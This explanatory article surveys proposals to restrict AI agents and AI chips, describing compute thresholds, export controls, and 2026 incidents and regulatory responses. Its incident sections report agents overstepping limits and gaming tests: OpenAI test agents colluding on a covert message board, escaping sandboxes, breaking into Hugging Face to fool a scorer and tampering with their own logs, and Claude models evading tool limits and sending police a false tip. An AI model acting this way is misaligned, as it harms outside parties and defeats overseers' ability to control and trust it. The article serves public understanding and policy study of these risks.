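# Proposals for governments to restrict AI agents and AI chips

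## AI agents, AI chips and what governments could restrict

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some lawmakers have asked governments to restrict artificial intelligence that acts on its own, the specialised chips it runs on, or both. Their proposals range from licences for chip exports to a worldwide ban on training AI above a certain size. Backers mainly argue that people could lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic results, and that AI could take people's jobs. A few controls already exist, above all the US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Most of the other proposals are still bills, draft treaties or open letters.

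### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions, such as running code or using websites. "Agentic AI" means the same kind of system. It has two parts. One is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The other is the agent program, a piece of ordinary software that repeatedly asks the model what to do next and carries out the answer. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, breaks the process into a loop:

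1. The agent program sends the model a description of the goal and the current state of the work, and asks for a next step.
2. The program carries out the step that the model's reply describes.
3. The program updates its record of the state with the result, and returns to the start.

Suppose someone wants an agent to fix a bug in some software. The agent program sends the model the bug report and a list of files. The model replies with the name of a file to open, and the program includes that file's contents in its next prompt. The model then replies with a corrected line. The program writes the line into the file, runs the tests, and sends back any error. This repeats until the tests pass or the program reaches a limit its author set.

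The model in this example never controls the computer directly, so the agent's programmer can decide which of the model's suggestions the agent will refuse. Newport notes that standard coding agents have long lists of commands they will not execute, even if the model proposes them. A programmer can also leave out the list, add hacking tools, and let the loop run unsupervised for days. Newport considers such agents dangerous but thinks ordinary coding agents, which millions of developers use daily, are mostly harmless. An agent has full autonomy when it can decide and act without a person setting its limits or approving its steps.

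A competent programmer can write a basic agent program in an afternoon, and anyone can copy one. A government that wanted to control agents through these programs alone would have to police ordinary software. A capable model is much harder to obtain, because building one takes an enormous amount of computation, which is done on AI chips.

### What the chips do

Training builds a model from data, and inference is running the finished model. During training, computers process vast amounts of text and other material and adjust the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

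Answering a single request takes a model far less compute than training it did. But Sastry, Heim and colleagues write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that popular models answer so many requests that inference, the running of trained models, accounts for most AI compute. They cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. Agents increase the amount of inference because every turn of the loop is another request to the model.

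An AI chip is a processor specialised for this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. Real training runs fall short of the peak, partly because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. Four quantities give the size of a training run:

total compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

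*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes one half for the third quantity when estimating training costs. With that value, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 2.6 million, or roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Five hundred chips would reach the same total in 60 days. A legal limit on total FLOP therefore applies to a slow run on few chips as well as a fast run on many, while a limit on FLOP per second restricts how quickly anyone can reach a given total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that both kinds of limit appear in the literature on AI treaties.

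The same formula shows why training the most advanced, or "frontier", models takes thousands of chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At half its peak speed, one H100 would take more than 30,000 years to do that much computation, while 1,000 would take over 30 years and 100,000 about 116 days. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The chips used in training have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally pack them into large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre in mid-2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion.

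### Who makes them

Very few companies can produce AI chips. Nvidia dominates their design, but AMD and Broadcom also design them (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026), and Google, Amazon and Huawei have their own chips. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Piyush Akimitsu uses figures from July 2026 to put one firm's share of the market for AI accelerators, another name for AI chips, at about 86 percent.

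Nvidia designs its chips but relies on Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung to fabricate them, according to its annual report as cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). According to Akimitsu, 92 percent of the most advanced fabrication of logic chips takes place in Taiwan. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one part. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that AI chip production needs fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

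Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world total had reached the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can restrict chips more easily than data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, track and withhold, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much power. This argument depends on the supply chain staying concentrated among a few suppliers, though, and China is spending heavily to build its own. Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, conclude that controls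 based on chips can work only for a limited time.

### Where a government could act

Between the factory and the working agent there are six points at which a government could step in.

- Chip making. Officials could inspect the plants, cap their output, or block exports of the machines they need. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found only two that would cap production.
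- Chip sales. An export control forbids or licenses the sale of listed goods to certain countries, buyers or uses. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and smugglers have worked to get around them. Seven of the eight proposals would also keep a register of where chips are.
- Data centres. A government can refuse permission to build, send in inspectors, or oblige cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check who their customers are.
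- Training runs. A compute threshold is a legal limit stated as an amount of compute. Above it, the law might require a developer to report the run, obtain approval for it, or not carry it out at all.
- Release of a model. Regulators could test a model before it goes on sale. They could also forbid developers to publish the parameters of powerful models. Once a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, nobody can recall it.
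- What a deployed agent may do. The law could bar agents from certain tools, require a person to approve certain actions, or make the company that runs an agent liable for the damage it does.

Restricting chips gives governments strong control over AI, but on its own it can't separate harmful uses from harmless ones, because the same H100 can run a hacking agent or a medical chatbot. A treaty meant to stop only some uses therefore also needs monitoring inside data centres, and seven of the eight proposals call for on-site inspectors. Chip controls also do little about an open-weight model that is already in circulation and small enough to run on a handful of chips. Rules about agents' conduct can target the harmful act itself, but they are harder to enforce because inspectors have no scarce object to count.

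### The two arguments for restriction

The catastrophic-risk argument starts from how developers make models. A model's behaviour emerges from automated training rather than line-by-line programming, and nobody can reliably say why a model made a particular choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. If developers reach superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, it could take control from people and keep it. It might then wipe out humanity to remove a threat to its goals, or as a side effect of pursuing them, and no one could learn from the mistake afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI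 came to outperform people at every task. Companies that see the danger keep going because they expect their rivals to, so the remedy has to bind all companies and eventually all countries. On this view, even a delay would help. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote a July 2026 call to slow down, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

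The labour argument applies even to agents that are not superintelligent and work as their makers intend. An agent that completes a whole task, rather than helping with part of it, may leave an employer with no reason to pay a worker. US Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that would halt the building of AI data centres, cites forecasts from people who sell or buy the technology. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects it to eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in the United States within a decade. The argument is that, without new laws, the owners of AI companies would collect the gains and workers would bear the losses, so governments should hold the technology back until they have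 policies to prevent displacement and share the wealth.

### Three calls and what became of them

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The proposed pause did not cover existing products or most research. The letter said the pause should be "verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it or how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". Days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) addressed the measurement problem by suggesting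 that the pause could cover training runs above some amount of compute.

No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop, and that a "race to the bottom" kept their executives from doing so. Musk's own company, xAI, later trained Grok 4. The letter also asked governments to track large training runs. In October 2023 President Biden ordered US developers to report any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

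The second call came from a study of AI risks that the US State Department commissioned in November 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person company, under a $250,000 contract. For the resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (2024), Harris, Harris and Beall spoke with more than 200 officials, experts and AI company staff. They wanted Congress to outlaw training models above a certain level of compute, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above the compute used to train GPT-4, and developers would need permission to train and release models above a second, lower threshold. The plan also included tighter controls on chip manufacture and export, and urgent consideration of a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. Harris and colleagues proposed judging how strict the rules should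 be by how long an outsider would need to match the best existing system from scratch, with 18 months as an example target.

The study carried a disclaimer on its first page that its views were not the State Department's. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training ban, and Congress has not adopted it. Harris and colleagues had recognized that limits on compute might one day stop working, because developers need less compute for the same ability as algorithms improve. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that, according to the think tank CNAS (2025), promotes American AI technology overseas, whereas the Biden administration had relied on restricting chips.

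On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the institute's 2023 letter, the prohibition has no end date. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did people with opposing politics. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists both the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures.

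No government has adopted the prohibition, and the leading companies have continued the work it would ban. The statement has had more effect on proposals. Sanders quotes it and the 2023 letter in the findings of his data centre bill. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California started from it to write a full draft treaty, adding the compute thresholds, chip inspections and enforcement powers that the one-sentence statement left out.

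## The agent incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and by October Anthropic had disclosed a series of less serious incidents with its Claude models. The US government had already acted in June, before any of these incidents became public, but its concern was that people could misuse two of Anthropic's models.

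### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. In each problem, the model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting the outside world. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it puts on its products to see what the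 models could do without them. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal system for storing software. By the end of the month agents were using that system as a message board and had found a way through it to the internet. On 4 July the agents overloaded the system and caused an outage. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the earlier activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know how far it went. Security staff closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the system, which wiped the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

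OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the week from 7 to 13 July. By their count, about 1,200 agents used the board and sent 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents later joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They joined gradually, as news of each success spread. Each agent was a separate run of a model, and OpenAI had intended the runs to work without contact with each other.

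The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one. They copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models or datasets it hosts. When it published its notice, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own networks, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

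Hugging Face caught the intrusion first, with software that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, its staff tried leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. So they used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. If governments had banned the publication of powerful models' parameters, as some have proposed, the defenders might not have had a model that worked. Hugging Face said that defenders should have a capable model of their own ready, but that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

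OpenAI was slower. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of its security alerts led it to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

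### Why the agents did it

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and some of them may have no solution. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. METR and Redwood found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any problem by cheating. But the agents expected the automatic scorer to reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they also tampered with the records of their own actions. The operation gained them nothing, and OpenAI says its version of the scorer never made such a check.

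Part of this closely fits the catastrophic-risk argument that a system pursuing almost any goal will find it useful to acquire power. On a small scale, some agents did this when they stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and credentials because the group might find them useful. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face fell outside its task and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". But the goal behind all of it was a test score, and other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. The test also called for hacking and allowed a great deal of time for it, conditions much like those in which Newport thinks agents become dangerous. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the models, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly it encouraged hacking.

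OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and a US bill to ban superintelligence cites it. The company quarantined Internal Model 1, built stricter sandboxes and cut back internet access. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

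### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

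The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

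On 9 October, Anthropic published a broader disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It covers tests and internal work in which Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It estimated that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported over the summer.

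In one incident on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a form about a real unsolved murder, filled in as though it might know something about the case. The model had been inventing tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, and one of those pages was on a site where the public can submit information about unsolved murders. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

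The police saw no sign of a breach and agreed that the tip, which never reached investigators, had done little damage. But the police site's spam filter caught it without Anthropic's involvement, so the small impact is little evidence of how well the company was supervising its agents. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) quotes the company attributing most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. OpenAI lists the same habit among the causes of the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it switched off internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches the behaviour.

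### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, before these disclosures, the US Commerce Department took the strongest action of any government that year against particular models. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for anyone who was not a US national. Mythos 5 was the company's strongest model for cybersecurity work, and Fable 5 was the version it had developed for the public. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

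Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order. The public account of its reasons therefore comes largely from Anthropic. According to a summary of that account by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were concerned about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's view that the order might rest on a "misunderstanding". Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but through a process set out in statute.

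The Commerce Department relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it also uses to control sales of AI chips. These let the department send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export, without first writing a rule for the whole industry. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Together, these provisions allowed one letter to cover French engineers in both Paris and San Francisco.

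Lawyers doubted that the regulations allowed such a broad order. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, found that the letter drew on provisions meant to keep goods from the military-intelligence services of specific countries, such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, but it knew of no precedent for using those grounds to demand a licence for every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

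An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether someone who uses Fable 5 receives an export at all. The user sends text and receives text back, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. The individual answers might count as exports, but the letter named the models without specifying which answers contained controlled information. Commerce could instead have tried to add such models to its list of controlled items.

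The two sides negotiated a resolution without waiting for a court ruling. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure in the United States, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Fable 5, the public model, remained unavailable. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day.

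In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to DW's description of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It also promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter containing that promise did not elaborate. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had been about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

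The episode showed that the US government can take a leading model off the market almost at once, without a new law. But other developers can learn little from the terms of the model's return about what would trigger such an order or what they would have to do to end it. The order also dealt with people misusing a model, and none of the published reasons concerned an agent acting against its developer's wishes.

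### Voluntary review in the United States

Apart from that order, the US government's review of new models before release depends on developers agreeing to it. The arrangement began in August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, part of the national standards agency NIST, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release so that it could test them and suggest safety improvements. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

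Government testers can find dangers that a company has missed, especially when judging them takes classified knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers. But a voluntary agreement gives the testers no power to hold a model back, and a developer that dislikes the process can decline to join. Anthropic's promise to cooperate on releases is hard to call fully voluntary, because the company made it while the government was keeping its two best models off the market.

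### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the general kind of law Anthropic said it wanted. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fiftieth of what Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training took. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

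On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. The report linked the plan to the companies' disclosures that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

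Whether the Act covers those events is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption puts the companies' internal tests beyond the Commission's reach. Their argument looks strongest for Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never intended to release, and weaker for Claude Haiku 4.5, which went on sale in October 2025, before it wrote to the Philadelphia police.

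The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial run outside the laboratory to gather data. The escape that reached Hugging Face's servers fits that definition poorly because it was accidental. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could withdraw a model from sale because it might harm customers, but would have no authority over the tests in which agents have already done harm.

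### Which restrictions would have reached these incidents

Requiring a licence to sell or release a model would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, because the model chiefly responsible was not for sale and its own developer was running it. An order like the one in June would not have stopped it either, since that order restricted foreigners' access and left an American company free to test its own models. Such an order could have prevented the British incident, but only by denying the UK institute's staff access to Mythos 5. That would not have been worthwhile, because the outside test revealed the model's behaviour.

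Rules for agents already in use would have had some effect if they had applied inside the laboratory. After the breach, OpenAI reran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and agent program in place, and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But a law could not simply require those safeguards everywhere, because testers remove them on purpose to learn what a model could do for someone who got around them, and regulators need that information too. A law could instead require such tests to run behind much stronger barriers, with live monitoring and someone authorized to stop them. OpenAI has adopted similar measures voluntarily, so it could also drop them.

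A duty to report incidents promptly would have made little difference in the case of the Philadelphia complaint. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, only nine came after Anthropic had found it. For the other 72, the company had nothing to report because it was not looking. A rule that a person must approve anything an agent submits to a public authority would have dealt with the case directly, but it would also have slowed down every harmless form.

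Limits on computing power apply earlier, by restricting which models can be built. A ban on training above a set threshold would have prevented the breach if Internal Model 1 exceeded it. Whether it would have is unclear, because OpenAI has said only that the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The ban would not have covered Haiku 4.5 unless the threshold were low enough to include small commercial models. Export controls on chips would not have applied, since these were American companies using computing power they were entitled to use. OpenAI expects models from other developers, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Rules on what a few large laboratories do internally would then no longer cover everyone able to run such agents.

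## The case against building fully autonomous agents

Some researchers want to limit how far any agent may act without human involvement, whichever model it uses. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months after the paper came out.

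### A scale of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues rate software from no stars to four, by how much of its behaviour the model decides and how much the programmers fixed beforehand. Take a shop that uses a model to deal with customers' emails:

- No stars, a "simple processor": the model summarises each email for a clerk, and nothing the program does next depends on the summary.
- One star, a "router": the model labels an email as a complaint or an order, and the program sends it to the matching queue.
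- Two stars, a "tool call": the model picks a function that the programmers wrote, such as an order search, and supplies the order number.
- Three stars, a "multi-step agent": the model decides which tool to use next and when to stop. It finds the order, checks with the courier, issues a refund and writes to the customer.
- Four stars, a "fully autonomous agent": the model writes new code and runs it. If it has no tool for refunds in a foreign currency, it writes a program that makes the payment through the bank's website.

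People still choose the set of tools that a three-star agent can use. A four-star agent can make itself a tool that its developers never thought of, and Mitchell and colleagues say developers should not build agents at that level.

To show that risk grows along the scale, they gathered descriptions of agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the promised benefits and dangers under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked what happens to each as the user gives up control. If the shop's model misreads an order number at no stars, the clerk gets a bad summary and may notice. At two stars the same mistake brings up the wrong customer's record, and at three stars the agent carries the mistake into every later step and may refund a stranger. Up to that level the developers control the code the agent can reach, so they can, for example,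 block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around the block in a way the developers did not foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people compared readings from separate warning systems.

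This position paper reports no experiments and does not compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy, so its claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on reasoning about each value. It acknowledges that some benefits rise too, including how much help an agent gives and sometimes how efficiently it works, yet it finds "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". Both can be true if a three-star agent already delivers nearly everything a user wants, but the paper does not show that it does. That assumption is weakest for programming, where the job is to write and run code.

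Mitchell and colleagues instead favour semi-autonomous agents, which leave some control with people. The shop could keep its three-star agent, give it a refund tool with a fixed maximum, and have a clerk approve anything larger. They ask for reliable ways to override agents, clear limits on what agents may do, and ways to check that agents stay within those limits. They mention policy as well as technical measures, but propose no statute, penalty or regulator.

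Some people want to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) in the hope that it will help end hunger or climate change, and some of them expect such a system to be fully autonomous by nature. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds it, people should keep some control over it. Their position is therefore compatible with very capable AI, unlike a ban on superintelligence.

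A legislator who tried to turn the paper into a ban would have to choose between two definitions. On the paper's scale, an agent gets a fourth star once the model creates and runs new code. Coding agents do this routinely, so a ban based on the scale would outlaw a product that millions of developers use. The paper's text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition would allow a coding agent that works inside fixed limits, but the ban would then work only if the limits held, and OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox.

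The stars are also only a rough guide to harm. An agent that can only click and type in a web browser has three stars, but it could still send the police a false tip. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants to cap computing power, looks at whether a system combines autonomy with generality and intelligence, rather than at autonomy alone.

### Who sets the goal

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden reach nearly the same conclusion with a different definition. They take three levels from a model published in 1990. At level one, a system achieves the objectives people set for it. At level two, it also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and at level three, it develops its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous when it is at level three and has no "responsible human oversight".

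On this definition, an agent that writes thousands of lines of code to reach its user's goal is not fully autonomous. But it can be hard to tell a new goal from a new way of reaching the old one. Adewumi and colleagues argue that AI can change its goals, and their evidence includes a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models tried to disable the controls over them when strongly pushed to pursue a goal. However, an agent that switches off a control to finish its assigned task may still have the goal it started with.

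Most of the 12 arguments concern models that learn the wrong values. Models can pick up prejudice and deceit from human data, exploit loopholes in how training rewards them, and write out reasoning that omits what produced the answer. Other arguments are that users may trust a machine without checking it, employers may replace staff, and a saboteur can sometimes plant a hidden fault in a model with fewer than 50 corrupted training examples.

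The evidence for a ban on full autonomy is thin. Adewumi and colleagues cite the OECD's count of AI incidents reported in the press, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then, from February 2023, rose past 600. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so many more people were using AI and many more reporters were writing about it. The count doesn't show whether more autonomous systems did more of the harm. The 15 cases in the paper's appendix include a hacked robot vacuum cleaner and offensive tweets by Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, neither of which is a clear case of a machine choosing its own goals.

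They also reply to six objections. One is that people slow progress down, so removing them would speed it up. They accept that keeping people involved is slower, but argue that removing them would leave them with nothing useful to contribute and take away their own autonomy. Another objection is that developers could make AI friendly from the start. They reply that developers already try, and that training on human ratings has produced models that flatter users and game their rewards. A related objection is that agents will cooperate with people and avoid getting in their way. They answer that an agent able to change its goals could abandon the goal of cooperating, so someone still has to watch it.

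More than 100 outside experts tested OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release. Adewumi and colleagues praise such company safety work but say it guarantees nothing. The remaining two objections to their case are philosophical. Some followers of Kant hold that acting autonomously means acting on moral principles, so a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues reply that human autonomy has not ended war or discrimination. Others say that no machine could rationally change its final goal, so there is nothing to fear. Adewumi and colleagues answer that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence.

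Like Mitchell and colleagues, they do not draft a law. They want the limit to be permanent, but they leave developers and others in each field to define responsible oversight for that field, so a company could claim to comply by keeping a person nominally in charge.

### Newport's narrower target

Cal Newport's proposal would leave most AI agents unrestricted. He wrote it in September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation. Coxon said he was resigning because he thought the companies were acting irresponsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

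Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks one kind could do great harm without that. It has four properties:

1. It has powerful tools and information for computer hacking.
2. Its developers have removed the guardrails that would make the model refuse dangerous or illegal requests.
3. The agent program has few or no checks on the actions it will carry out.
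4. It runs for a long time, sometimes days, without supervision, and its programmers have made it persistent, so it keeps asking the model for something new to try.

An agent must have all four to count. The agents that attacked Hugging Face nearly fit the full description. Ordinary coding agents usually lack the first three. Newport cites an OpenAI scan of "tens of millions" of records of coding agents at work, which found no high-severity incidents. He wants companies to stop making the dangerous kind more powerful, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI could drop it with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". He suggests that Congress might intervene, but offers no wording for a law.

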